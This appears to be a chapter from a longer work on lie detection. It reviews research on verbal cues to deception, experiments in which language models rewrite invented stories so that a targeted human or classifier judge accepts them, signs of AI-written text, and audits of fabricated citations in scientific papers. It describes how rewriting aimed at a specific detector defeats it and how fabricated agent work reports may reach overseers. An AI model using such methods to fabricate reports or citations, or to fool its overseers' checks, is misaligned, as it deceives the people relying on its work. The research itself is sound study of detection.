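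Even that finding did not hold when researchers repeated one of the experiments. In the original, 84 ferry passengers described their plans for the day, and those telling the truth mentioned more specific times, with an effect size of 0.54. Kleinberg, Warmelink and colleagues (2018), in *The first direct replication on using verbal credibility assessment*, followed the same procedure with 79 passengers on a Dutch ferry and found no difference. Their data were 3.6 times as likely if the effect did not exist as if it did. Liars also gave more details of place than honest passengers.

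The difference in verifiable details between true and false accounts grows when the interviewer warns people that somebody may check what they say. Ribatti, Lanciano and Curci (2026), in *Detecting Malingered COVID‐19 Symptoms Using the Verifiability Approach*, asked 410 people to write to a doctor for a sick note. Half had had COVID-19 and half had to invent it. Without a warning, the honest writers gave 4.7 verifiable details on average and the feigners 2.4. With a warning, the honest writers gave 11.0 and the feigners 2.3. The warned feigners gave more details of all kinds than the unwarned ones, 14.9 compared with 9.1, but the extra details were not checkable.

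However, Ribatti and colleagues cite an earlier study in which feigners who received the warning made up verifiable details and wrote longer statements than honest people. The size of the warning's benefit is also uncertain. One early experiment found an effect size of 1.14, but when Verschuere, Schutte and colleagues repeated it with 72 participants in *The verifiability approach to deception detection* (2021), the effect size was 0.50.

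Brennen and Magnussen (2022), in *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues*, note that most studies of verifiability were too small and that the method's inventors co-wrote many of those with the largest effects. They also cite a simulation by Timothy Luke, which showed that even if no cue to lying worked, a slight preference among journals for positive results could produce evidence much like what has been published. *Indirect and Unconscious Deception Detection* replies that such reanalyses rely on studies mostly from before 1998 and mostly about nonverbal behavior, and so miss dozens of later studies of what people say. This is a fair defense of verbal cues as a group, but it does not show how much publication bias has inflated the effects in the table.

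### Judging by detail alone

Counting details in a transcript is slow, and most people deciding whether to believe someone rely on an impression. In *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023) ran nine studies to test whether such impressions improve when people attend only to detail.

Their first three studies used students' written statements about their last 15 minutes on campus. The honest students had simply been there, while the liars had just staged the theft of an exam. In the second and third studies, which had 338 judges between them, some judges rated how truthful each statement was, using any cue they liked. On a scale from −100 to 100, they gave true statements an average of 27 and false ones 25, so they did no better than guessing. Judges who rated only how detailed the statements were gave true ones an average of 37 and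 false ones 15. When the researchers classified the statements in one study using a cut-off from the other, they were right 65% to 67% of the time with ratings of detail, 69% to 70% with ratings of verifiability, and 50% to 52% with unguided ratings.

In the sixth study, four interviewers questioned 44 people face to face, rated the detail of each account from 0 to 10, and believed everyone who scored at least six. They correctly classified 91% of the honest people and 67% of the liars. Honest people were about 2.7 times as likely as liars to score six or more, so a score in that range would raise an even chance of honesty to 73%. Liars were more than seven times as likely as honest people to score below six. These ratios are rough because the study included so few people.

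The last two studies compared detail alone with a combination of four cues: detail, emotion, unexpected complications and admitted gaps in memory. Judges using detail alone were right 59% of the time in one study and 66% in the other, compared with 54% and 59% for those using all four. Verschuere and colleagues think people struggle to combine conflicting cues.

Zickfeld and Elbæk (2025), in *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"*, repeated this comparison with 549 new participants. Those who judged by detail and had an explicit rule for turning their rating into a verdict were right 67% of the time, compared with 64.2% for those using four cues and 62.4% for those who judged by detail without the rule. The advantage over other verbal cues is therefore small at best and seems to depend on having a rule. Zickfeld and Elbæk did not retest the more striking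 result, that detail beats unguided intuition.

### From averages to one person

Vrij, Fisher and Leal (2022), in *How researchers can make verbal lie detection more attractive for practitioners*, consider total detail the best verbal cue to lying but advise against using it. One of their reasons is that nobody can count details during a live interview, and it was unclear whether interviewers could estimate the number. The study with four interviewers, published a year later, suggests that interviewers can estimate it. The more serious objection is that a liar who knows the test can pass it by talking more.

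Liars can add detail when prompted or coached. Interviewers sometimes play a *model statement*, a recording of someone describing an unrelated event in great detail, to show how much detail they expect. Vrij (2020) reports that honest people and liars then add similar amounts of detail. In *Let Me Inform You How to Tell a Convincing Story*, researchers taught participants some of the content criteria, and scores rose in every age group except six- to eight-year-olds. It is less clear whether coached liars can match honest speakers. Amado and colleagues found only three usable comparisons, all too small to settle the matter, and the liars scored higher in one of them.

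Vrij, Fisher and Leal prefer to count complications, such as failing to find a friend who was waiting at a different entrance. In one experiment, liars still reported fewer complications than honest people after learning that complications were the cue. But the pooled effect for unexpected complications in the table is less than half that for total detail, so any gain in robustness may come with a weaker signal.

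Even without coaching, nobody knows how much detail a particular person should give. Socially anxious people tend to give less, and people who monitor the impression they make tend to give more. The amount also depends on the event and the interviewer's questions. Brennen and Magnussen cite calculations for content analysis that assume an effect at the upper end of the estimates. By these calculations, a cut-off strict enough to catch 95% of lies would also reject 75% of true statements, and one that rejected only 1% of true statements would catch fewer than 9% of lies. Amado and colleagues describe a similar problem in cases of partner violence, where fabricated statements met up to 13 of the criteria. To avoid believing any of them, an expert would have to require 14 criteria, and would then recognize only 36% of the true statements.

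This problem may not show up in experiments where judges read a dozen statements, because they learn what a normal amount of detail looks like. Dando, Sandham and colleagues (2024), in *Arabic within culture forensic interviews*, showed each of 217 Arabic-speaking observers a single interview with either an honest man or a liar. Overall, 66% judged correctly, but accuracy fell to as little as 23% when the researchers told observers to judge by detail. The study used only one interview of each kind, so the liar may have been unusually forthcoming. An overseer with only one account to judge cannot rule out the same possibility.

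A cut-off is also unfair to honest people who remember little because they paid little attention or the event was long ago. The honest students in the campus studies had an easy task because they were recalling the previous 15 minutes. Content analysis partly allows for poor memory by counting an admitted gap as a sign of truth, with an effect of 0.25, but a witness who admits a gap still loses points for every missing detail.

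The opposite error arises with *embedded lies*, false claims inside a mostly true account. The student could describe a real walk in the park from the day before, with every sight and smell drawn from memory and only the date false. In *When lies are mostly truthful*, Loconte and Kleinberg (2025) had 1,042 people write a true account of an event in their lives, then a deceptive version that would bring them some advantage, such as a job or an insurance payment. The deceptive versions were typically about two-thirds true, and the writers based most of the lies on their own past experiences. A language model trained for the task distinguished the true accounts from the deceptive ones with 64% accuracy. A rich account may be good evidence that its author went through something similar, but the claim that matters can still be false. Scoring the student's story would miss the false date, which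 could be exposed by checking with Anna.

### What depends on a human author

The explanation from memory assumes an author who perceived the event and stored its sensory context. It doesn't apply to authors who form no such memories, and it may not even apply to everything people talk about. The ferry passengers were describing plans, so neither the honest ones nor the liars had perceived the events, which may be why the replication found no more detail in the true accounts.

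People who make up an account presumably hold back detail because inventing it is tiring and because they expect a check and want to avoid being caught. The mission experiments suggest that these motives can reduce detail even when people remember the events completely. The motives can also change quickly, since showing people a model statement or teaching them the criteria is enough to make them say more, and a language model can now invent the detail for them.

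When Ribatti and colleagues warned their participants about checks, the honest writers could add appointments, test results and names because these existed. This advantage comes from having access to the facts and does not depend on human psychology. An AI agent that has run a set of tests has it too, although it lacks human memory and fear of exposure.

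## What changes when a language model writes the account

The two reasons people leave detail out of a lie don't apply to a language model. A model has no memory of anybody's walk in the park, whether or not the walk took place, so it can't draw on memory to make a true account more detailed than an invented one. It has also learned from the many descriptions of real events in its training text how such descriptions usually read, including details like the smell of cut grass and the flooded path.

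A language model can add a detail by writing a few more tokens. It can also easily keep the story consistent, because the sentences it has already written stay in its *context window*, the text it can read while it writes. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026) describes a gift book of 366 first-person "memories" from the life of a professional author. A chatbot drafted the entries, and its documented inputs were a template and a quotation for each day. The entries average 543 words and total 198,949.

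The context window can partly serve as a memory. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), models either read a word or supplied one, and then had to identify which they had done. They recognized every word they had supplied, because it was still in the window. They were also right at least 90% of the time about words they had read, when they had reproduced the word correctly. Likewise, an agent can copy the duration of a test run only while the output is in its window.

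### Rewriting invented stories

In *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks*, Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025) measured how much a language model can help a human liar. They used an existing collection of stories about personal events. Some contributors had described something that happened to them in the previous six months and summarized it in two or three sentences. Others had received only a summary and invented a story to fit it. In the test set, the researchers left the 243 true stories unchanged and had the model rewrite the 262 invented ones to seem true.

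In the first experiment, 981 people each rated ten stories. Some rated how truthful the stories were, and others rated only how detailed they were, the shortcut that had worked in the campus studies. Two classifiers, programs trained on labeled examples to sort texts into categories, judged the same stories. One was a small language model, and the other was a simpler program that used only the words and short phrases in each story.

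Before any rewriting, people who rated truthfulness did no better than chance. People who rated detail did slightly better, giving a random true story a higher rating than a random invented one 58% of the time. This advantage is much smaller than in the campus studies, perhaps because the true stories were up to six months old and the invented ones were based on summaries of real events. The language-model classifier was right 78% of the time and the word-based one 64%.

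GPT-4-turbo then rewrote the invented stories in two ways, both meant to convince human readers. Ratings of detail no longer reliably separated true stories from invented ones. In one version, people rated the rewritten stories as more truthful than the true ones, at 6.3 out of 10 compared with 5.9. The classifiers were more reliable. The language-model classifier was right 71% and 77% of the time on the two versions, and the word-based classifier 64% and 65%.

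People's performance fell slightly in this experiment, but the margins of error were wide. The second experiment gives clearer evidence. A newer model, GPT-4o, rewrote each invented story twice, once to mislead people who judge by detail and once to mislead the word-based classifier. Another 302 people rated the stories for detail. In both columns below, chance is about 50%.

| Invented stories | People rate a true story as more detailed | Word-based classifier is right |
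|---|---|---|
| As first written | 58% | 64% |
| Rewritten to mislead people | 50% | 63% |
| Rewritten to mislead the classifier | 61% | 51% |

Rewriting reduced a judge's accuracy to chance only when it was aimed at that judge. The model rewrote each story once, without feedback. Another 244 raters found that the rewritten stories fitted the summaries as well as the originals did, so the model did not succeed by changing the events.

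Even after the rewriting, length still helped distinguish the true stories. The versions aimed at people averaged 242 words and the true stories 360, yet both scored about 6.9 out of 10 for detail, so readers apparently responded to how detailed the writing felt rather than how much information it held. A judge who always picked the longer story as the true one would have been right about 70% of the time, though this cue would disappear if someone asked the model for longer stories.

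### What a second, different judge adds

An overseer can use this asymmetry by adding judges that rely on different cues. The word-based classifier still flagged 77% of the lies that GPT-4o had rewritten to mislead people, so it would have caught many that a person judging by detail accepted. But it also flagged 53% of the true stories. If a story were equally likely to be true or invented, a flag from this classifier would raise the probability that it was invented from 50% to only 59%. The language-model classifier was more useful as a second judge. In the first experiment, it flagged 77% of one set of rewritten lies and only 23% of true stories, so its flag would raise that probability to 77%.

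As with witnesses, agreement among judges adds little if they share a weakness, as ten people would if they all judged accounts by their detail. More judges also mean more false alarms. If three judges each wrongly reject 5% of genuine accounts, independently of one another, an overseer who accepts only the accounts that all three pass will reject about 14% of genuine ones.

The protection also depends on what the fabricator knows. Kleinberg and colleagues did not test rewriting aimed at several judges at once, and their results don't suggest it would be impossible. A fabricator with access to the judges' scores doesn't need a description of the judges, and a model gets such scores when developers train it against a detector.

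### Turning lies into truths and truths into lies

In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) compared Llama 3.3 with people at the same task and at its reverse. They trained a new classifier on stories from the same collection, and it was right 78% of the time. They then selected stories it had classified correctly with high confidence. Each human participant rewrote one story to reverse the classifier's verdict without changing the meaning, and Llama 3.3 did the same for a series of stories. Both had up to ten attempts per story and saw the classifier's verdict and confidence after each one.

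The researchers dropped 70 rewriting sequences by people because raters found that the rewrites strayed from the original meaning, and 52 by the model because a version was too short. This left 501 sequences, 223 by people and 278 by the model. The table gives the share of sequences that reversed the verdict.

| Task | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Make a lie pass as true | 52.7% | 90.6% |
| Make a true story pass as a lie | 52.2% | 4.2% |

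To make a lie seem true, people used fewer words about thinking and raised the story's score on a computerized version of the reality monitoring criteria. To make a true story seem false, they did the opposite. The model instead shifted both kinds of story toward what the classifier labeled as true. Two other models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3, were also better at disguising lies than at making true stories look false.

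Pfründer and colleagues call this a truth default. They think the model lacks a statistical representation of how liars write, so its text reads as truthful whether or not it is meant to deceive. One possible cause is that developers train models to be honest, which in practice mostly means factually accurate. Deception would then be a matter of false content rather than writing style. They add that a classifier trained to find signs of lying will label a story true once those signs are gone, and that rewriting a whole story can remove many of them at once.

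The measured changes in wording support the first part of this explanation. The part about training is a conjecture, since all three models had been through such training and the study had none without it for comparison. The results also concern a single classifier that generalized poorly, as it was right only 51% to 59% of the time on four other collections of true and false statements.

When Llama 3.3 was asked only to paraphrase the lies, the classifier judged 35.4% of them true after one attempt, compared with 53.8% when the model was asked to mislead. Some of these verdicts may have changed because the study began with stories on which the classifier was unusually confident. Even so, translating, summarizing or polishing a statement could unintentionally change a classifier's verdict.

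The model's versions passed even though, on average, they mentioned fewer times and quantities than the originals and their wording was less concrete. In one story, the narrator picks up her niece at about nine in the morning for a waffle breakfast. A human participant kept the time, while the model left it out and added a line about "lasting memories". The model's versions still scored higher on reality monitoring, because that score also counts emotional words, which the model used more often, and subtracts words about thinking, which it used less often. An automated score for richness can therefore rise while checkable information decreases.

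The researchers also trained separate classifiers to tell rewritten stories from originals, and these recognized the model's rewrites with 99% to 100% accuracy and the human rewrites with 70% to 77%. So the model's rewritten lies, which passed the first classifier nine times out of ten, would almost always have failed a test for machine rewriting. But such a test shows who wrote the words, not whether the event happened, and an honest person may also ask a model to tidy up a statement. It can't help with an AI agent's work report, because a model writes the report whether or not the agent did the work.

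### When the detail itself looks wrong

A fabrication can also contain more detail than a genuine text. For *TIMECAPSULE*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) trained a language model only on texts from 1800 to 1875, so that it would write Victorian prose without modern knowledge. They then showed 20 paragraphs, ten genuine and ten generated, to two English scholars. One identified all ten generated passages and remarked that they were often "a touch more concrete and clear" than real Victorian prose, which tends to wander. The other accepted four of the generated passages as genuine, including one about life in a country parish that he thought was real because it was so boring.

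The scholars did much worse with the genuine passages, rejecting nine of the 20 they judged between them. One dismissed a passage by Anthony Trollope as "bad writing mimicking a known cadence". The other rejected an excerpt from Dickens because it contained the phrase "brick-and-mortar", which he took for 1990s business jargon, although Victorians used it too. The scholar who identified every generated passage therefore called 14 or 15 of his 20 passages generated. He was only 2 to 2.5 times as likely to call a passage generated when it was generated as when it was genuine.

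The study had only two experts and 20 passages, so it cannot show how often excess clarity reveals that a text was generated. Grigorian and Yaghoobian present it as a way to learn how scholars reason, and its two experts used opposite cues. One was suspicious of clear, concrete prose, and the other trusted dull prose.

Wikipedia's editors have judged far more text. Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Contextuality and Contradictions*, collected 11,882 tags that editors placed on pages they believed to contain AI-generated text between October 2024 and September 2026. Editors gave a reason for 6,046 of them. The most common reasons simply pointed to a community page, either an essay listing signs of AI writing (40% of reasons) or a noticeboard for suspected cases (30%). Among the reasons that described the page or its author, these were the most frequent:

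| What the editor pointed to | Share of reasons |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary typical of language models | 24.3% |
| A pattern of AI use by the same contributor | 21.7% |
| Superficial analysis | 16.0% |
| Promotional tone | 13.2% |
| Undue emphasis on significance | 8.6% |

The editors mostly complained about text that stresses a subject's importance without saying much about it. Too much detail is not among the 25 most frequent labels. According to the essay, quoted in Literary Hub's *Here's a handy guide to help you spot AI writing*, models "sand down specific, unusual, nuanced facts" and replace them with more common, flattering statements. The Decoder's *Here's how to spot AI writing, according to Wikipedia editors* reproduces an example that calls the Algerian city of Douéra a "dynamic hub" close to the capital and praises its "coastal charm".

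The scholar who found generated prose too concrete was comparing it against a different standard, so this only seems to contradict that finding. Morgenstern and colleagues argue that readers become suspicious when writing doesn't suit its setting. The high school and university students they surveyed in Vermont tended to see neutral, unemotional text as a sign of AI, while Wikipedia's editors objected to enthusiasm. Some students said AI writing was "too detailed" and others said it was bland. As with human accounts, the normal amount of detail depends on the setting.

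An overseer may recognize fabrications more easily by reading many accounts, since invented details that look unique in one may recur in others. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) compared stories by ten models and by people. On its measure of how similar an author's stories are to one another, nearly all the models scored 80% to 90%, while the human writers as a group scored 30.8%.

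The editors came to rely less on the text. In December 2025, about 80% of their stated reasons mentioned some feature of the writing. By September 2026, fewer than 20% did, and more than 80% cited an outside source, usually the noticeboard. Three editors placed most of the tags, but the same shift appeared later and more weakly among the others. A reader can tell from a noticeboard link that the community has already discussed a case, but not what was wrong with the page.

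### The cost of rejecting genuine text

Morgenstern and colleagues recorded why editors placed tags but did not test whether the tags were correct. Wikipedia's *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Guide* says that even heavy users of language models identify AI-written text correctly only about 90% of the time, so an editor who tags ten pages has probably made at least one false accusation. People who rarely use the models do little better than chance.

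The guide's estimate assumes that about half the pages an editor examines are machine-written. If only 10 in 100 are, and the editor correctly identifies 90% of each kind, the editor will flag nine machine-written pages and nine human ones, so half the flags will be wrong. If an overseer's accuracy stays the same, a larger share of the work they flag will be genuine when fabrication is rarer.

Those errors are more common with machine-translated text. Morgenstern and colleagues cite a test in which 14 automated detectors correctly classified 96% of human-written texts in English, but only 76% of human-written texts that had been machine-translated into English. A more basic reason that human and model styles overlap is that models learned to write from human text, including the work of Wikipedia's editors. The editors acknowledge this in their own list, in a passage that FlowingData quotes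 in *Signs of AI writing on Wikipedia* (2025).

Publishing the signs can make matters worse for honest authors. A tool called Humanizer turns the Wikipedia essay into a list of patterns to remove from AI-generated text, and by November 2026 more than 63,400 GitHub users had starred it. A fabricator who uses it is tailoring the text to the judge, as in the rewriting experiments. Honest authors who don't know about the list keep their dashes and formal vocabulary, and stay under suspicion. Some of the students also saw the remark "this feels very chatgpt" as a way of dismissing an argument without answering it. Morgenstern and colleagues expect people to avoid more and more ordinary ways of writing for fear of such accusations, and noticed themselves worrying about every dash and list of three.

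How suspicious an overseer should be depends on the harm each kind of error would do. If trusting a fabricated test report would leave a developer with nine hours of repairs, and rejecting a genuine one would mean spending an hour rerunning the tests, the developer should reject any report with more than a 10% chance of being fabricated. But wrongly rejecting an agent's warning about a security flaw may leave the flaw open, and wrongly rejecting a student's essay may punish somebody who did nothing wrong. In these cases, a suspicion based on style alone will seldom be strong enough to justify rejection.

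## Fabricated citations

Overseers can look up almost every detail in a citation, so they have less need to judge it by its style. A reference in a scientific paper usually gives the authors, title, venue (a journal or conference), year and pages. Many also include an identifier such as a DOI, a registered code that leads to the publication online. Public databases hold these details for most published research. But peer reviewers seldom check references, and language models can write convincing ones for works that do not exist.

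### Anatomy of an invented reference

A 2025 paper on computing education cited "Novice Programming Mistakes: A Large-Scale Replication Study", by "Andrew et al. Luxton-Reilly", on pages 36–42 of the proceedings of a 2020 conference. In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) checked each field of this citation. The proceedings exist, and Andrew Luxton-Reilly is a real researcher who helped check the citation. But "et al." stands between his first name and surname, no article in the proceedings begins on page 36, and no known paper has that title.

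The page numbers make the reference look as if somebody had copied it from the proceedings. They also make it easy to test, since a reader can open the volume at page 36. A reference with only "Luxton-Reilly, 2020" would look careless, but to refute it a reader would have to go through everything he published that year. The presence of any field in a reference has a likelihood ratio near 1, because a model writes details such as page numbers as readily as an author copies them, but looking the field up can provide strong evidence either way.

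Many invented references borrow their parts from real publications. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, calls them chimeric. One of his examples mixes up two conferences on language processing, EMNLP and ACL:

| Field | Invented reference | Real paper it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Zhang, Chen and Zhao | Zhu, Cheng, Chen, Zhuang, Huang and Zou |
| Title | "REPE: Representation and Prediction-Level Alignment", with a subtitle about multilingual tasks | "Code-Switching Can be Better Aligners", with a subtitle about the same kind of alignment |
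| Venue | EMNLP, main proceedings | ACL, short papers |
| Year | 2024 | 2024 |
| Identifier | A DOI in the right format for the venue | A different DOI |

A model without a search tool could produce such a reference by writing one likely token after another. The name of a language-processing conference is likely to follow a title about multilingual alignment, and a DOI with the publisher's usual prefix is likely to follow that name. Each field fits the ones before it, but nothing ensures that they all describe the same publication. İlter cautions that the references alone cannot show how they arose. An author working from memory or a faulty reference manager could make some of the same mistakes. However, two of the papers he studied repeat the same invented co-authors or use generic pairs of names, which makes independent human errors less likely.

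A fake reference can look real when only one field is checked. Two of İlter's nine chimeric references carry the correct identifier of the paper they distort. One cites Self-Refine, a 2023 paper by Madaan and colleagues, but invents the authors and adds "with GPT-4" to the title. Anyone who follows the identifier will reach a real paper on the right subject. Searching by title fails for other references, such as one described by Denny and colleagues that has the title of a real 2023 paper but the wrong year and three authors who did not write it. A checker therefore has to find one record and compare every field of the reference with it.

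A mismatch may be an honest error or a fault in the database. Denny and colleagues examined 828 references whose listed authors seemed not to match the publisher's records. In 229, the published paper was correct and the publisher's data were wrong. İlter found a real *Nature* feature credited to "Jo, A.", apparently because software had picked up part of the illustrator's name, Pawel Jońca.

### Three large audits

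Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published the best-known audit in *The Lancet* in May 2026. According to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026), it covered 2.47 million papers from the open-access part of PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical research, and checked the 97.1 million references that had a PubMed identifier. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports that a program compared each reference with the record for its identifier. When the two disagreed and further filters did not explain why, the program searched four databases for the cited work. It recorded an error if it found the work under another identifier, and a fabrication if it did not find the work at all.

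The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 contained at least one. By 2025 the figure was one in 458, and among papers from early 2026 (up to the seventh week) it was one in 277. Of the affected papers, 91% had only one or two. The worst case mentioned in Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) was a paper with 18 fake references out of 30. The fake references matched the paper's narrow surgical topic and named real urologists.

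Topaz's group estimated that 91% of the references it called fabricated really were, so about 360 of the 4,046 may be genuine. It did not estimate how many fabrications it had missed. The audit skipped more than a fifth of all references because they had no PubMed identifier, and an invented reference may be especially likely to lack one. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which produces medical reviews, also complained in Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) that the letter gave too little detail about its methods.

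Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, studied 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from PubMed Central and three preprint collections. They searched for each title in two large databases, removed entries that were not academic references, and looked up the remaining titles in Google Scholar. Some real references never match because a program garbles the title or the source is obscure, so the researchers measured the share of unmatched references before language models came into wide use and counted only the later excess over that baseline as hallucinated.

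By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv (biology), 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science) and 1.91% on SSRN (mainly the social sciences and law). If those trends lasted until December, the four collections gained 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025. The method misses a fake reference that uses a real title. It may also miss one that several papers have copied, because it accepts a title that Google Scholar shows in several reference lists. It could overcount if real references became harder to match after 2022, for example because more of them were to work too recent to be in the databases.

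The two audits differ widely on how many hallucinated references PubMed Central contains. Zhao and colleagues estimate that it gained 8,140 in August 2025, twice as many as Topaz's group found in its open-access part over more than three years in the *Lancet* audit. In late 2025, about 0.013% of the references checked in the *Lancet* audit were hallucinated, roughly a twentieth of the rate Zhao's group estimated for August. The *Lancet* figure is probably too low because the audit required references to have an identifier, while Zhao's estimate includes anything else that raised the number of unmatched titles. The audits agree more closely on timing, with both finding a steep rise from mid-2024.

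Moderators and reviewers catch few fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the non-existent references submitted to arXiv get past its moderators, who do not systematically check reference lists. The team also checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there.

Names in hallucinated references are 22.2% less likely than names in real references to belong to a known researcher. The names that do match tend to belong to prominent researchers, who have 68.8% more publications than those in comparable real references. An invented reference may therefore look trustworthy partly because the reader recognizes a name.

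A third audit, *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026), used more manual checking. It extracted about 742,000 references from 17,842 papers at the 2024 and 2025 meetings of the language-processing conferences ACL, EMNLP and NAACL. It kept references that mentioned arXiv or one of these conferences, searched several databases for their titles, and flagged 2,950 papers with at least one title that had no close match. Checking these by hand confirmed an invented reference in 20 papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025, a rise from 0.28% to 2.59% of all papers.

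These figures are lower bounds. The search ignored most references to journals and books, and would miss a fake whose title was nearly identical to a real one. Sakai and colleagues stopped checking each paper at the first confirmed fake, so they don't know the total number of fakes. But they may have counted some badly garbled references to real works, because they treated a reference as hallucinated if the nearest real paper differed in at least two important fields. Some authors may have copied such errors from Google Scholar or a reference manager rather than inventing them.

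### How 17% became 0.14%

An audit can also wrongly count real citations as fabricated. In January 2026 İlter reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models referred to works that don't exist. After a reader asked how this figure fitted the paper's breakdown of errors, İlter rechecked everything and replaced the paper with a correction in November.

The original program read the references from PDF files. Extracting text from a PDF sometimes removes the space between a DOI and the next word. The program then looked up the DOI and the word as one identifier, found nothing, and recorded the reference as a hallucination. It also mistook pieces of tables and captions for references, and it extracted no references from 16 of the 50 papers.

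For the new audit, İlter used the source files in which the authors had typed their references. These contained 9,281 references, of which 9,012 were scholarly works he could check. The program verified 8,645 automatically and found that another 41 were real works with faulty identifiers. İlter reviewed the other 326 with help from the language model Claude and judged 13 to be fabricated, nine of them chimeric. The 13 were 0.14% of the references he could check (95% confidence interval 0.08% to 0.25%), and all of them came from four of the 50 papers.

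None of the 939 citations that the first audit called phantoms was among the 13 real fabrications. At least 652 of the 939 were ordinary references to real works. Nine of the 13 fabrications were in papers from which the first program had extracted nothing.

The new figure has weaknesses too. No second person checked the verdicts, and for 280 of the 326 references İlter relied on the record the program had found and on general knowledge of the literature. But even if all four references he couldn't resolve were fake, the rate would be only 0.19%.

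Sakai and colleagues also read references from PDFs, and checked each flagged paper by hand to catch the resulting errors. Zhao and colleagues, who used PDFs for part of arXiv, subtracted the pre-2023 rate of unmatched references. This corrects for extraction errors as long as they remain equally common.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose a tool catches 95% of invented references and wrongly flags 1% of real ones. At İlter's rate of 0.14%, 100,000 references would include 140 fakes, of which the tool would flag 133. It would also flag about 999 of the 99,860 real references. Only 133 of the 1,132 flags, about 12%, would be right.

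This tool is 95 times as likely to flag a fake reference as a real one, so most of its flags are wrong only because fakes are so rare. If 1.91% of references were fake, as on SSRN, about 65% of the tool's flags would be right. At either rate, a reference that passes is almost certainly real.

Actual audits have had similar results. Of the 2,950 papers that Sakai and colleagues flagged, 295 (10%) contained an invented reference. İlter's improved program marked 49 references as possible fabrications, and five of them were fabricated. It classed the other eight fabricated references as partial matches because their titles resembled those of real works.

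Current tools perform much worse than the one in the example. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five current tools on 104 references from three documents. They had checked these references by hand and found problems in 33, ranging from wrong DOIs to works they could not trace.

| Tool | Problem references flagged (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) | Likelihood ratio of a flag |
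|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 1.9 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 2.0 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 2.2 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 1.0 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 1.9 |

If these ratios held at a prevalence of 0.14%, only about 0.3% of even the best tool's flags would be correct. The test was small, and some tools may suit other documents better. HalRef, for example, is designed for papers in the ACL's layout. Badalova and Mayr recommend using the tools only for a first screening, because many false alarms come from misread PDFs and gaps in the databases.

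An overseer can learn more by counting the flagged references in a paper. In the ACL audit, only 5% of papers with one flagged reference contained a confirmed fake, compared with 61% of those with four and all ten of those with nine or more. Sakai and colleagues explain that extraction errors rarely affect several references in a row. Invented references often come in groups, presumably because an author who pastes in one unchecked reference from a model pastes in others.

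İlter adds that a tool should distinguish a work it could not find from one it could not check. Databases sometimes block automated queries, and many theses and workshop papers are in no database. A tool that treats every failed search as a fabrication will wrongly flag real citations of such works.

### Whether the work exists, contains the words and supports the claim

All of these audits and tools check whether a cited work exists. To rely on the citation, an overseer also needs to know whether any quoted words are in the work and whether the work supports the claim.

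İlter's correction shows how a citation could pass the first two checks and fail the last. It begins by repeating the finding it withdraws, that "17.0% of citations in 50 recent survey papers" led nowhere. An author could quote those words accurately, cite a real paper with a correct identifier, and still mislead readers about what it found.

Some search tools prevent invented references instead of detecting them afterward. Tay, who heads data services at Singapore Management University's library, explains how tools such as Consensus, Undermind and Elicit can do this. The software retrieves real papers and labels each one, and a language model cites those labels in its answer. Ordinary code then rejects any label that is not on the list of retrieved papers. The model can't get around this check by writing a more convincing reference. In an informal test, Tay ran 100 references from Consensus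 and Undermind through a checking service, which flagged seven as suspicious. All seven were real works with faulty details.

This protection depends on the database. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of works in Google Scholar that exist only as entries in other papers' reference lists. If search tools include such entries, an invented work could pass as a retrieved one.

Ordinary code can check a quotation by searching the text of the cited work, as long as it allows for small changes in punctuation and spacing. Getting the full text is harder, since many papers are behind paywalls. The five tools in the table compare only bibliographic details, so they do not check quotations. A missing quotation is strong evidence of a problem, although the author may have quoted a different edition or a translation.

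Checking whether a source supports a claim requires understanding both. Tay mentions SemanticCite, which reads the full text and classifies each claim as supported, partially supported, unsupported or uncertain. Other tools use a language model to judge whether a passage implies the claim. None of these tools is fully reliable, because the model checking a source can misread it just as the citing model did.

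Zhao and colleagues think that real works cited for claims that don't appear in them are more common than invented works, and harder to detect. For the same reason, Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that the *Lancet* audit had picked "low-hanging fruit". People miscited real works long before language models existed. The rate of invented references is therefore a poor guide to how many of a paper's citations an overseer can trust.

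### Sanctions and a court case

Institutions disagree about how to penalize authors for invented references. Tay reports that arXiv now bans authors for a year if there is "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check what a language model wrote, such as a hallucinated reference or a leftover comment from the model. After the ban, a peer-reviewed venue must accept an author's paper before arXiv will. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced the rule on X and explained it in an interview with *Nature*. Requiring incontrovertible evidence is sensible given the base rates, since banning authors based on an automated flag would mostly punish innocent people.

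Two former medical journal editors, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, want journals to retract any paper with a hallucinated reference. Topaz thinks a correction may be enough when the reference is incidental to the findings. At the time of his audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers.

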